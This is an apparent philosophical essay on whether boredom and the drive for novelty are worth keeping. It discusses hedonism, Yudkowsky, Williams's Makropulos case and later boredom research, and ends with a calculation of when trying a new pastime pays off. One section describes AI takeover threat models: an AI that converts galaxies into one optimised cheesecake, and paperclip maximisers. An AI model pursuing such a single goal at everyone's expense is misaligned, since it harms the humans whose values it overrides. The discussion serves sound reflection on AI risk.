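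The online essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* attacks hedonism's claim that only pleasure matters. Today, anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve somebody's life, because only living things feel pleasure. Better technology could make it possible to create pleasure without improving anyone's life. A computer might simulate a man proposing and the woman saying yes, then run that moment on a loop, which would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. It might also leave out other people altogether. If a thousand people know one another, each mind has to represent 999 others, whereas a thousand Robinson Crusoes need only represent trees and rocks. The author would not want a universe full of excitable butterflies sipping nectar from marigolds, even though that might turn out to be the most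 efficient source of pleasure.

A hedonist might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires something like a life, with plans and a sense of time. The author thinks this is unlikely, and also irrelevant. Someone who believes that only GDP matters, but would stop pursuing it if it no longer made people better off, really cares about people being better off. Similarly, anyone who would reject the butterflies even if they were the most efficient option already cares about something besides pleasure.

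One hedonist in the comments replies that the highest pleasures are probably rich experiences, and expects the pleasure a mind can feel to grow faster than the computing power it uses. If so, the best future would contain vast interconnected minds. This is a good answer to the butterflies, but the commenter also imagines these minds continuing to grow, which means they have not yet settled into anything. A consistent hedonist could still accept the butterflies, and the GDP comparison does not show that this would be a mistake.

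A different commenter has learned a form of meditation that produces intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes he gets bored, though the pleasure is just as intense, and he is tempted to go and do something less pleasant. He infers that he doesn't always want as much pleasure as he can get. Defenders of the stable optimum can answer that they would remove this boredom. But his report suggests that keeping pleasure from fading would not be enough to make someone stay in that state.

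Some readers of *Utopic Nightmares* would accept an optimum but object to making everyone the same. People enjoy having friends who aren't their clones, so a mixture of types might be happier than any one type alone. A reader of MacAskill's proposal in the Forethought newsletter likewise thinks variety is good because it is better for the people who live with it. On this view, the best world would not consist of copies of the best kind of person. The essayist regards the liking for different friends as a human trait that future beings might lack, and asks why we couldn't produce the happiness it brings directly. This reply relies on hedonism and brings back the looped proposal and the butterfly. If the essayist instead keeps different kinds of friends in the optimum, it can still be stable, but its inhabitants will differ from one another.

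The most uncompromising reader would rather die than take a drug for endless happiness. He values creativity, among other things, for its own sake, and regards living in a steady state or a repeating series of states as morally equivalent to death. He therefore rejects the first step of the argument, because his desire for new things has nothing to do with boredom. The essayist grants that people who prize discovery today might agree with him, but asks why his view should be objectively true. The reader replies that it is a value judgement.

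## The case that losing the drive for novelty would empty the future

The reader who would rather die than live in a repeating state offered this as a value judgement and did not argue for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the future of AI, thinks humans generally share something like that judgement. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he tries to name the few human qualities that matter most. He calls this a fool's errand, but settles on sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thinks that if our descendants lost any one of these, the future would lose most of the value we can expect from it. He adds that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these three.

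Yudkowsky uses "boredom" on that list mostly to mean a desire, not the unpleasant feeling that nobody enjoys. In *Value is Fragile*, he describes it as our desire not to do "the same thing" over and over again. This is the novelty drive, together with some standard of what counts as the same. The woman at the lake who loses only the ache and still wants new things has therefore kept what he wants to protect, and so have Pearce's future people, provided their curiosity really survives. Yudkowsky is arguing against the stable optimum.

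### What ought to bore us

A desire not to repeat oneself can't sensibly apply to everything. Nobody would want to get bored with breathing, though it involves the same motions for decades, and a digital person wouldn't want to get bored with switching transistors. Yudkowsky starts from a rule he proposed in *Complex Novelty*, that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it gives you no new insights. Breathing gives us none, so the rule needs exceptions, which he finds at the two ends of a scale.

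At the bottom are things like breathing and cell division, which are so simple that we can't avoid repeating them and which everything more interesting depends on. At the top are constants like thinking and caring about sentient minds, which make us who we are and still leave an immense range of particulars open. As an example of boredom at the top level, Yudkowsky imagines someone who is working out the laws of physics and suddenly gets bored with changing beliefs to fit observations, because it feels like playing the same video game over and over. This person decides to believe anything said on 4chan, an anonymous message board, which would put an end to the discoveries.

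Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time ought to bore us, and slightly recolouring the pixels shouldn't help. Yudkowsky says that something is new, roughly, if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. This definition also excludes some things that don't repeat. One commenter on his essay mentions the digits of pi and random noise, which get boring very quickly because they contain no larger pattern to find.

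Other commenters suggest a simpler rule, that we don't get bored with anything we do as a means to something else. Players don't tire of making Mario jump, because jumping gets him to the next platform. This rule explains why breathing and reasoning don't bore us. But a production-line job is a means to a wage, and it still bores people. And we don't care about our friends as a means to anything, yet caring about them is among the last things we would want to get bored with. Yudkowsky's two exceptions are clumsier, but they fit these cases better.

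Whether something looks repetitive also depends on the level at which one views it. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that is never bored, since every game brings new opponents and positions. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees that in every game it has evaluated a position, sorted the possible moves, extended the best one and started again. He admits to a small, "unreasonable" fear that fully understanding intelligence would similarly make all of existence boring to him. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he already knows in the abstract how learning works and still isn't bored with it, and because a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt that level from boredom.

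That last remark is a concession. If a mind may edit its boredom to escape one kind of tedium, a defender of the stable optimum will ask why the woman at the lake may not do the same. Yudkowsky would have to answer that the chess program still learns something from each game, while she has nothing left to learn from the afternoon. The dispute then depends on whether learning matters for its own sake.

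### How a way of exploring became an end in itself

Pearce argues that natural selection kept boredom because it served our genes, so we have no obligation to keep it. Yudkowsky accepts much the same history but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

In Yudkowsky's account, evolution couldn't give animals the goal of leaving descendants along with the ability to work out when exploring would help. It gave them desires that usually had the right effect, and those desires persist even when the effect is absent. People enjoy sex even when they use birth control, and they want new experiences even when the experiences are useless. Exploring helped our ancestors find things, and we now want it for its own sake. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect every intelligent being to get bored, since an efficient machine might explore only as far as its goals required.

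This history explains how novelty could have become a terminal value, but it doesn't show that it did. If people wanted new things only to escape the discomfort of boredom, as *Utopic Nightmares* supposes, evolution could have produced that too. To decide between the two accounts, one has to imagine the discomfort gone and ask whether anything still seems to be missing.

### Civilisations with other kinds of boredom

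Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored differently from us. In one civilisation, nobody values novelty for its own sake, and everyone plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered, forever. Machines without consciousness may do the tedious search for a better game. The players are having a marvellous time, but Yudkowsky expects us to find their civilisation dull. He adds that they might just turn themselves into orgasmium if they also had no fear of life becoming too simple.

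Other aliens want novelty as much as we do but count much smaller differences as new, so changing the shade of a pixel slightly is enough to keep a game fresh. They are like the woman for whom a new ripple on the lake makes a new afternoon. They see their own lives as varied, though to us they seem to do one thing forever. Yudkowsky therefore thinks a drive for novelty isn't enough, because it also has to respond to differences that carry some insight.

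He then considers the opposite case, a more easily bored species, which might look at one day of one human life and ignore the rest of us. We would find their civilisation needlessly chaotic, and lower in quality because they wouldn't play any game for long enough to get good at it. Each side would find the other worth visiting only if their boredom resembled ours. We would then recognise the skill in their art and find it unlike anything we had already seen.

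The easily bored aliens are awkward for Yudkowsky's position. They dismiss us for much the same reason that we dismiss the lovers of pixels, and he neither has nor claims to have a neutral standard that would prove them wrong. He is describing what human beings judge worthwhile, and he thinks that anyone who wants a wonderful and strange future is also relying on a human value. His complaint about quality does at least imply that more novelty isn't always better, and that a civilisation does well within some range of novelty-seeking. A commenter likewise proposes that creatures somewhat less easily bored than the median human might still be worth creating, but that past some point they wouldn't be. If so, a redesigner could turn the novelty drive down a little without disaster.

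### What exactly would be lost

*Value is Fragile* claims that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky's first example is boredom. He describes a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the desire not to repeat itself, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach. He concludes that human value has more than one component for which "if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null", though he doesn't say this about every component. *In Praise of Boredom* is less absolute, saying that losing the drive for novelty would lose "most of the expected value" of the future. Yudkowsky says the full argument would include about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, so *Value is Fragile* mostly states the conclusion rather than proving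 it.

The claim that losing the drive for novelty would empty the future applies to minds powerful enough to arrange everything around them. If such a mind doesn't object to repetition, and one experience is even slightly better than the others, it will choose that one every time. Indifference alone wouldn't eliminate novelty. Egan's Peer never seeks new pursuits but keeps getting them, and an ordinary person who lost the drive would still have to deal with weather, neighbours and a changing job.

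The argument also requires that the other values count for very little once novelty has gone. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of enjoyment, contact with reality and novelty, and a world of endless replays scores 1, 1 and 0. Averaging the scores gives that world two-thirds of the maximum, while multiplying them gives it zero. Yudkowsky offers no formula, but his argument needs something much closer to multiplication.

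Multiplying seems right for consciousness. He also imagines an unconscious machine that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, and says that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be". Multiplying is less obviously right for novelty, because each replay of a good afternoon still contains friendship and pleasure. On a middle position like MacAskill's, where further copies add less and less, a billion years at the lake would be worth only a little more than, say, a century there. A vast future of replays would then be nearly worthless compared with what it might have been, though not worthless in itself.

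Yudkowsky also worries that nobody would undo the loss. He argues that valuable things come about because someone who values them acts to create them, so once the drive for novelty is gone, nobody is left who would want it back. Pearce worried that contented people might get stuck in paradise because they might not look for something better. People without the drive for novelty could find something better and fully understand it, but still have no reason to care.

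### Artificial minds that never get bored

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, apply this to AI in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they address people who expect a superintelligent AI to value variety because they think nothing truly intelligent could keep doing the same thing. They reply that curiosity and boredom are one way of getting certain work done. Someone who hears a squawking noise in the bathroom feels curious and goes to look. An AI might go and look without feeling anything, because odd noises have proved worth investigating before.

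They also doubt that we could win such an AI over by describing how delightful curiosity is. They compare this to offering people a drug that makes them feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors so they can drive somewhere, such as to buy groceries, and the drug wouldn't make them better at that. It might make them worse, if they stood in the car park opening and closing the door. An AI that already gathers all the information it needs would likewise see no point in taking a pill that made it curious.

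In an example about boredom, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy over its first million years, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake and never repeating one. Once it expected only infinitesimal improvements, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it wouldn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they have simplified the example and expect real AIs to want far messier things. For its first million years, the AI would look more adventurous than any human gourmet, so watching a mind try new things may not reveal whether it values novelty.

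They allow that an AI could have a real taste for novelty, because language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the supplement, argues that an AI that valued fascination could almost certainly make something more fascinating than people out of the same matter. So keeping the drive for novelty is not enough to make a future good, even though losing it may be enough to ruin one.

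### How much this resembles wireheading

Besides the mind that replays one experience, *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has become "its own experience machine". It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things. This is wireheading with a wider range of feelings. This state is also close to Pearce's most literal promise, that the thrill of witnessing the Creation could fill every second of a life.

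In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls meeting a milder version of this idea in conversation, when the futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. When Stock objected that they would be far more fun than doing the science, Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if someone really makes it and someone enjoys it.

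| | Wireheaded mind | Mind that feels false novelty | Mind that replays its best experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it feels | Pleasure | The thrill of discovery | Whatever the best experience contains |
| What causes the feeling | Direct stimulation | Direct stimulation | The experience itself, such as a swim with friends |
| What is missing | The things that normally give pleasure | Real discoveries | Anything new after the first round |
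| Whether it is deceived | Not necessarily | Yes, if it trusts the feeling | No |

None of the three minds feels that anything is wrong. They are like a driver who has set the fuel gauge to always read full. *Against Against Boredom* illustrates this with a toy model of an agent that tries to maximise the number of future states it can reach. The agent's feelings equal the change in that number plus a constant, so once the number stops changing, only the constant is left. An engineer who made the constant positive would give the agent endless bliss without increasing the number of states it can reach. The essay objects that such an edit would improve our feelings but not our well-being.

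The model clarifies the objection but gives it little support, because it is built on the assumption that options are what matter. A hedonist would say that well-being consists of the feelings themselves, so the engineer has done the agent an enormous favour.

As the last column shows, the woman at the lake still gets her pleasure from the afternoon itself. She knows she has lived through it thousands of times, and it may be as rich as any in a human life. Someone who refuses Stock's pill because it would cut them off from the world can't object on those grounds to her first afternoon, or to her ten-thousandth taken by itself. They need a separate reason, that a good thing loses its value when it is repeated. A person could consistently refuse the pill and accept the lake. Yudkowsky rejects both, but his case against wireheading doesn't apply to repetition. His case against repetition has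 to rest on our reaction to the aliens and their video game.

### People who are happy with repetition

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this reaction was widely shared. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked Yudkowsky whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

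One reply asked whether these people eat the same food every day, or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. Their lives look uniform only from a distance. Another commenter thought these people would find real sameness unbearable, and suggested that people may value novelty when they think about distant things, even if they rarely act on it day to day. Others pointed out that people can learn without calling it learning, as a football player does when practising field goals. Much of the fun of video games may be the brain's reward for having learned something.

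These replies deal with half of Hanson's point. A banker who makes money the same way for thirty years has far more variety than someone reliving one afternoon ten thousand times, so his contentment is poor evidence that he would accept the replay. The replies are weaker on Hanson's question of why people want variety. If they want it for status or amusement, insight may be Yudkowsky's measure of novelty but not everyone's. He might answer that he was describing how boredom should work in the long run, since he expects our actual boredom to follow cruder cues such as predictability and effort. That answer defends the proposal but makes it harder to present as something people already value.

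Looking for hidden variety also has a drawback. One commenter rewatches *King Kong* and *Halloween* partly because he notices something new each time. Someone else replied that if "novelty" covers literally watching the same film again, we may need another word. The aliens with their pixels could use the commenter's defence, since they also notice something new each time. Yudkowsky can accept this defence for the film only if what the viewer notices amounts to an insight, which may be unlikely on a tenth viewing of *Halloween*.

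Another commenter pointed out that tastes differ. Some people can enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, while others must have each new instalment of Final Fantasy, a series of long adventure games. People who love bowling aren't bored by it, even if it is boring by Yudkowsky's standard, so a benevolent AI would waste resources by forcing ever more complicated games on them. The commenter proposed splitting the universe's resources in half. The lovers of complexity would use up their share exponentially fast, and the bowlers would make theirs last much longer. This is a good answer to anyone who would impose the search for novelty on everybody. It also leaves half the universe's resources to people who keep exploring, so the future would not be empty even by Yudkowsky's standard.

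### How fragile value is

In *An even deeper atheism*, an essay about how far we can trust minds whose values differ from ours, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to worthless outcomes. He says people tend to take this lesson from Yudkowsky. The best argument he has found for it is roughly that two sets of values can agree closely in the situations we normally meet, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of possibilities, where the agreement may break down. The best outcome by one set of values may then be no better than a random one by the other. For example, two friends who differ only about repetition might choose the same house and the same holidays, but if each had a galaxy to fill, one would fill it with variety and the other with copies of one afternoon.

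Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight, and says that someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are quite particular kinds of small difference. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But software trained to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. A system that learned human values from examples might likewise make many small errors and still keep the taste for novelty. Grace's point matters a good deal for AI, but it offers less reassurance about people who set out to remove boredom from themselves, because they would be making the change deliberately, not through an error in learning.

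Carlsmith's other difficulty concerns his own friends. Yudkowsky treats a mind that is content to repeat the best experience as a threat to all value, but some of Carlsmith's friends endorse doing exactly that, and others endorse optimal experiences with no contact with reality. If they would still think so after careful reflection, Yudkowsky's view puts them in the same category as "paperclippers", his stock example of AIs that turn everything into paperclips. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis that reflection would lead everyone to value novelty convenient, and says nobody has yet defended it. Without it, the distrust may spread much further. Hedonists with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might regard one another's ideal futures as worthless, and people could end up trusting only themselves, and only until a book changed their minds. Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view,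 but he thinks some of Yudkowsky's commitments push in that direction.

Carlsmith also disagrees about how bad the result would be. Though "no fan of experience machines", he thinks a universe filled with bliss would be worth giving up a lot for if the alternative were paperclips. On that judgement, pleasure keeps much of its value without novelty, which fits averaging the scores rather than multiplying them. Both men offer only intuitions here. Carlsmith's seems easier to share, since few people would be indifferent between a billion happy replays and a heap of paperclips. One can share it and still think the replays would be a terrible waste of a universe.

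In Carlsmith's view, much of the danger comes from imagining that a single agent will take control of everything and optimise it to the limit. Nobody has had that power so far, and people with very different values have mostly got by without learning what their neighbours would do with it. Likewise, one person who settles at the lake for ever takes very little from anyone else, but a ruler who settled everyone there would take nearly everything Yudkowsky values. Carlsmith also warns against relying too much on a balance of power, because sharing the world among many agents does not help if none of them cares about anything good. On Yudkowsky's view, some of those who hold power would have to keep the drive for novelty.

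## The case that boredom tells us something true

Yudkowsky wants to protect the desire for new things but sees little value in the discomfort of boredom. Other philosophers defend that discomfort, or at least the capacity for it, because they think a bored person has often noticed something true about their situation. On their view, taking boredom away from someone in a dull situation is like taking fear away from someone who has met a dangerous dog, because the person feels better while the situation stays the same.

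This view owes most to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who put it forward in an essay on immortality, *The Makropulos Case* (1973).

### Elina Makropulos

Williams took his title and his example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Janáček made into an opera. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tests an elixir on her that adds 300 years of life per dose. She becomes a celebrated singer. In Williams's telling she is 342 when the dose runs out, though David Beglin notes in *Immortality, Boredom, and Standing for Something* that she is 347 in the play. She could take another dose, but nothing excites her or makes her happy any more. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses the elixir and dies.

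Williams thinks EM is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to someone like her has already happened. He expects the same for anyone who lives long enough, but this is true only if a person's interests must run out. Even if they don't have to, he could still be right about why EM is bored.

Williams explains why EM has no reason to go on by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Many desires are conditional, meaning that they matter only if we are going to be alive anyway. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to live that long. A categorical desire doesn't assume that one will be alive, so it can be a reason to stay alive. Wanting to care for a child or travel the world can be a desire of this kind. Williams imagines someone who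 rationally considers suicide and decides against it. The desire behind that decision can't be conditional on being alive, because it determines whether the person will be. Most people have many categorical desires and could lose one without losing their reason to live, but EM has none left.

Williams then sets two conditions for a future that I have reason to want. I must be the person who lives it, and it must offer some hope for the aims I have now. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls these the identity condition and the attractiveness condition. The philosopher Aaron Smuts takes Williams to mean that I must keep exactly the same categorical desires for ever. He objects that this is far too demanding, since people change their aims bit by bit and remain themselves. Gorman agrees that the demand would be implausible but thinks that reading of Williams is uncharitable. He still finds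 Williams "frustratingly unclear" about how closely my later aims must be related to my present ones.

The conditions apply to redesigned minds as well as to long lives. Suppose the woman at the lake is writing a history of her town and wants to see her daughter finish medical school. An engineer offers to remove her habituation and her desire for new things, after which she would stay at the lake for good. She would probably still be the same person, so the offer may meet the identity condition. It fails the attractiveness condition, because she would never finish the book or see her daughter graduate. A woman who mainly wanted to spend more time with those two friends would have much less reason to refuse.

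### Thinking the boredom away

Williams argues that removing boredom from an endless life, while leaving everything else the same, wouldn't improve the person's circumstances. It would only make the person less aware of them. He calls EM's kind of boredom "almost perceptual in character", and thinks it registers how poor her relation to her surroundings has become. He grants that people can be bored because they haven't noticed or appreciated enough, but says they can also escape boredom because they haven't noticed or reflected enough. We could keep an immortal man content at every moment, he says, by removing whatever awareness would have reminded him "of other times, other interests, and other possibilities".

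The pill that makes every swim feel like the woman's first works in much the same way, and it is natural to say it hides something from her.

It is less obvious why remembering other possibilities should make anyone discontented. The philosopher Connie Rosati argues that imagining them is a remedy for boredom, and for most of us it surely is. Beglin suggests that Williams worried that commitments lose their significance as they pile up. If I learn that you have 600 "close" friends, I will doubt that I am really one of them. Similarly, a man who has put hundreds of people and projects at the centre of his life over the centuries may find, when he remembers them all, that none of them stands out. If he forgets the others, he can devote himself wholly to the latest one, but only because he has a false picture of his past.

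Williams's readers disagree about what a bored person perceives. In *Boredom and the Divided Mind* (2015), Vida Yao thinks a bored person perceives features of an activity or situation. On this view, EM senses that everything is the same, and this both explains and justifies her boredom. Beglin thinks the problem lies in EM herself. If your phone dies while you're stuck waiting for an appointment, your surroundings are to blame for your boredom, but EM lives among things worth doing and can't engage with them. Gorman thinks her boredom is an emotional reaction to having no categorical desires. He argues that merely lacking such desires isn't enough, since a Sleeping Beauty who had never formed any wouldn't be bored in her sleep.

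If Yao is right, the ten-thousandth afternoon at the lake may be just as boring after an edit as before it, whatever the woman now feels. If Beglin is right, it depends on the edit. If the edit removes only the ache of boredom, the afternoon still goes stale. Her relation to her surroundings is as poor as before and she feels it less, which is what Williams objects to. If the edit instead removes her habituation and her desire for new things, every swim absorbs her and she wants the next one. That edit has arguably repaired the relation, so boredom would now give her a false impression of it. To object to this edit, Williams would have to say that a person can relate poorly to surroundings that absorb her completely.

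### A guide to what to do next

If boredom is a way of noticing, it should help people decide what to do. In *On Being Bored Out of Your Mind* (2004), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that it does. We can easily see when to give up a means, such as a route to work that has become slow. It is harder to see what reason anyone could have to give up something they want for its own sake, since it was never supposed to lead to anything else. Millgram's answer, as Elpidorou and Ros Velasco summarise it in *Philosophy of Boredom*, is that boredom lets us examine and review these final ends. He compares this to the way plants grow towards light. In a passage quoted in Kieran Setiya's *The Sense of an Ending* (2009), he says we have "a kind of intellectual phototropism", in which involuntary interest and boredom push us towards new ends.

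Setiya objects that this doesn't explain why we need to be pushed. It seems circular to defend boredom for pushing us toward new pursuits if we would be content with the old ones without it. A defender of the stable optimum would agree with Setiya that it would be "more economical, surely, to have our interests last forever."

Setiya's own suggestion helps Millgram more. He wonders whether only things we can complete can hold our interest. An aimless walk is pleasant but not interesting, while a philosophy problem is interesting until we solve it. If Setiya's suggestion is correct, a person is right to be bored with a solved problem, because there is nothing left to do. But an endless afternoon at the lake could still be pleasant, and that may be all its defenders want.

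The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou has developed a more detailed account of boredom as a signal to move on, most recently in *The anatomy of boredom* (2025). He holds that a state counts as boredom because of its function, which is to help regulate how a mind engages with its surroundings. In the chapter *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, he compares this to temperature control. A heating system needs an acceptable range, a sensor, a way to compare the reading with the range, and a boiler that comes on when the room is too cold. Boredom helps regulate cognitive engagement in a similar way. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, call the acceptable range a "Goldilocks" zone, which a person may leave because an activity seems meaningless or because they are struggling to pay attention to it. Elpidorou adds that good regulation also requires prediction, as when someone takes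 a novel to the dentist's to prevent boredom.

In an earlier book, *Propelled* (2020), Elpidorou argued that people who couldn't get bored wouldn't notice when a situation was unsatisfying or monotonous, and wouldn't do anything to get out of it. This resembles Williams's argument, but the comparison with a thermostat supports a weaker conclusion. It gives any mind a reason to keep track of whether it is getting what it needs, without showing what the mind should need. If you put on a jumper and turn the thermostat down from 20 degrees to 15, the thermostat is no less accurate than before. A designer could likewise change how much stimulation a mind needs.

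Boredom is also a vague signal. Elpidorou himself thinks it directs us only to do something more interesting. Arina Pismenny (2022), in *Boredom and Its Values*, notes that bored people might do housework, play Candy Crush or smash windows at an abandoned factory. A bored person may be right that something is wrong and still choose a remedy that makes things worse. For *Fast forward to boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,223 participants, mostly on switching between online videos or skipping within them. Participants switched when they were bored and believed that switching would help, but it left them more bored and less satisfied, even when they could choose whatever they liked on YouTube.

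### Can boredom be mistaken?

If boredom can show us something true, it must also be able to mislead us. Philosophers say an emotion fits its object, or is apt, when the object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear presents things as dangerous, so in Pismenny's example it fits a large, aggressive dog that is about to attack, but not a friendly puppy. An emotion can fit without being useful, as when fear of a rickety bridge stops you from getting across. It can also be useful without fitting, as when excitement about a dull but important lecture helps a student learn.

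This kind of assessment makes sense only if boredom is about something. *Itchy Feet* contrasts depression, which affects how someone experiences the whole world, with fear of a particular thing, and argues that boredom is sometimes like the fear. Dorothea in *Middlemarch*, for example, is bored with one particular thing rather than just being in a flat mood.

Yao gives examples of mistakes in both directions. A driver finds the Nevada desert maddeningly dull. After a friend says she has been too dismissive, she looks harder on her next trip and notices streaks of colour and patterns that the wind carved into the rock. She decides that the desert is interesting and that her boredom was a mistake. An exhausted person makes the opposite mistake when they enjoy a rerun of a bad sitcom only because they are too tired to notice how boring it is.

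Yao also discusses John Rawls's imagined mathematician who takes pleasure in counting blades of grass. She suspects that his mind is elsewhere, or that he isn't fully experiencing what he is doing. She also finds something unnerving in the idea of being "unborable", a word she takes from David Foster Wallace's novel *The Pale King*. An unborable person would be fascinated by any activity. Harry Frankfurt's philosophy of love suggests a more favorable view. Frankfurt thinks that loving something makes it valuable to the person who loves it, so someone who could take a lasting interest in anything would always have something valuable in their life. Yao replies that we want to know the person is engaged with things that are actually interesting.

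Yao doesn't think that boring things are always worthless. An excellent song can become boring when we hear it too often, and jigsaws may be pointless, yet we understand why people enjoy them. This is a problem for *Itchy Feet*, which argues that boredom can help us abandon worthless projects like Casaubon's scholarship. If she is right, being bored by the scholarship shows at most that it is dull, and plenty of worthwhile scholarship is dull too.

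Pismenny considers four accounts of what makes something boring and rejects them all. If boring things are just the things that bore us, boredom can never be mistaken. A second account says that dullness is subjective, as people say of beauty, but many people think we can be mistaken even about works of art. If boring things are meaningless things, hardly anything is boring, because people can find meaning in a speck of dust or the noise of a refrigerator. And if boring things are those that don't serve our goals, an important lecture can't be boring, though some plainly are. Yudkowsky's test, whether there is anything left to learn, would be a fifth account, but someone who enjoys a hot bath without learning anything doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

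Yao also allows for differences in taste. A person who prefers cities might see every streak of colour in the desert and still be bored, and Yao doesn't think this person has missed anything. But if two people can look at the same desert equally carefully and disagree without either being wrong, a woman who loves her ten-thousandth swim in a lake may just have unusual tastes. Yao has a better case against a mind that can't be bored. Someone who finds everything fascinating can't learn anything about what is in front of them from their fascination, just as they couldn't learn the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. This objection may not apply to the swimmer, who might still be bored by counting grass.

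### How well the view survives its critics

Tired and depressed people are often bored by things they would normally enjoy, so critics can say that boredom is too unreliable to be worth keeping. In *The Good of Boredom*, Elpidorou defends only passing boredom, not the lasting tendency to get bored, which often occurs with depression and anxiety. Calling boredom's errors misfires also implies that it can work properly at other times, which supports his side. Similarly, people who are afraid of puppies have a reason to correct that fear, but not to get rid of all fear.

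Even so, boredom is hard to interpret. Yao notes that some students are bored in class because they can't follow the material, and others because they grasped it quickly and want to move on. The first group should ask for help and the second for harder work, but a student can't tell from the feeling alone which group they are in. On Danckert and Elpidorou's account, a tired student's boredom may even be accurate, since the student's attention is failing. The student's only mistake is blaming the lecture. Boredom therefore seems most useful to people who treat it as a reason to look for its cause. Someone who has been bored by everything for years, and has looked for a cause without ever finding one, might reasonably prefer to lose the feeling.

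Critics can also argue, as Pearce does, that a signal need not hurt. Williams has little reason to disagree, because he objects to losing awareness, and a woman who finds the tenth afternoon disappointing by her own raised standards is still aware that it is dull. It is hard to believe that a dull afternoon deserves suffering, even if someone insists that only an unpleasant feeling can fit a bad situation. That view is plausible for grief, since mild delight wouldn't fit the news of a friend's death.

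Contented rest is a harder case for Williams. Beglin mentions the comfort of sitting in a park on a sunny day, which people can enjoy again and again. Someone on a park bench may know there are museums nearby and be happy where they are. Williams says only that a lack of boredom *can* be a sign of not noticing enough, so he needs some way to tell when it is. His example of the immortal man suggests reminding the contented person of other times, interests and possibilities, and seeing whether the contentment lasts. The person on the bench would probably still be happy to stay. The woman who took the memory pill might be badly shaken to learn how many times she had already experienced that afternoon with the same surprise.

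The woman who has lost both her habituation and her desire for new things would pass this test. She remembers every earlier round, and could tell you that she has nothing left to learn from the afternoon and that there are hills she has never seen, though she doesn't care. Williams's defenders might say that she knows these facts without appreciating them, like someone who can explain why a joke is funny but never laughs. But people who don't care for whisky can still taste it properly, and she may be indifferent to the hills in the same way. We can't tell from the comparison with perception which description is right, so critics of the edit would do better to rely on the attractiveness condition and ask what happened to the book and the daughter.

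That objection doesn't apply to a being whose designers made it this way from the start. It never had a book to finish or a longing for the hills, so it hasn't lost sight of anything it used to care about. A dog that is thrilled to fetch the same ball for the hundredth time doesn't seem to be misperceiving the ball. Dullness may depend on what a creature needs and wants, in which case a being that needs no variety can be right not to be bored. The dog would be missing something if dullness were instead like the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers, which are there whether or not anyone can see them.

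A mind without boredom could still be wrong about whether it is achieving its own aims. Suppose it wants to understand its two friends, and after ten thousand lunches with them it feels that it is still getting to know them. They have said the same things every time, so it is mistaken, and some form of boredom might have alerted it.

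## Whether a mind without boredom would stop improving

Suppose the woman at the lake has lost felt boredom, habituation and her taste for new things, but still wants each day to be as good as it can be. Nothing pushes her away from a pleasant pastime, so she might settle for the first one she likes and never find a better one. Pearce took this worry about getting stuck seriously. How much she should search depends partly on her values, but much of the answer can be calculated.

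### When a trial is worth making

Suppose her afternoons at the lake are worth 10 a day on a new scale. She could try a different pastime, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 12, and one day is enough to find out. An untried pastime is worth 6 on average, so she loses an average of 4 on the day she tries it. There is a one in six chance that the new pastime is better than the lake, and when it is, it is better by 1 on average. The trial therefore adds an average of 1/6 to each later day. It takes 24 days to make up for the loss, so she should try the new pastime if she will have more than 24 days left afterwards.

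As her best pastime improves, she gives up more by trying a new one and can expect to gain less. If her best so far is worth b, a trial loses her an average of b − 6, then gains her an average of (12 − b)²/24 a day.

| Best pastime so far | Average cost of a trial | Average gain per later day | Days needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.17 | 24 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.042 | 120 |
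| 11.5 | 5.5 | 0.010 | 528 |
| 11.9 | 5.9 | 0.0004 | 14,160 |

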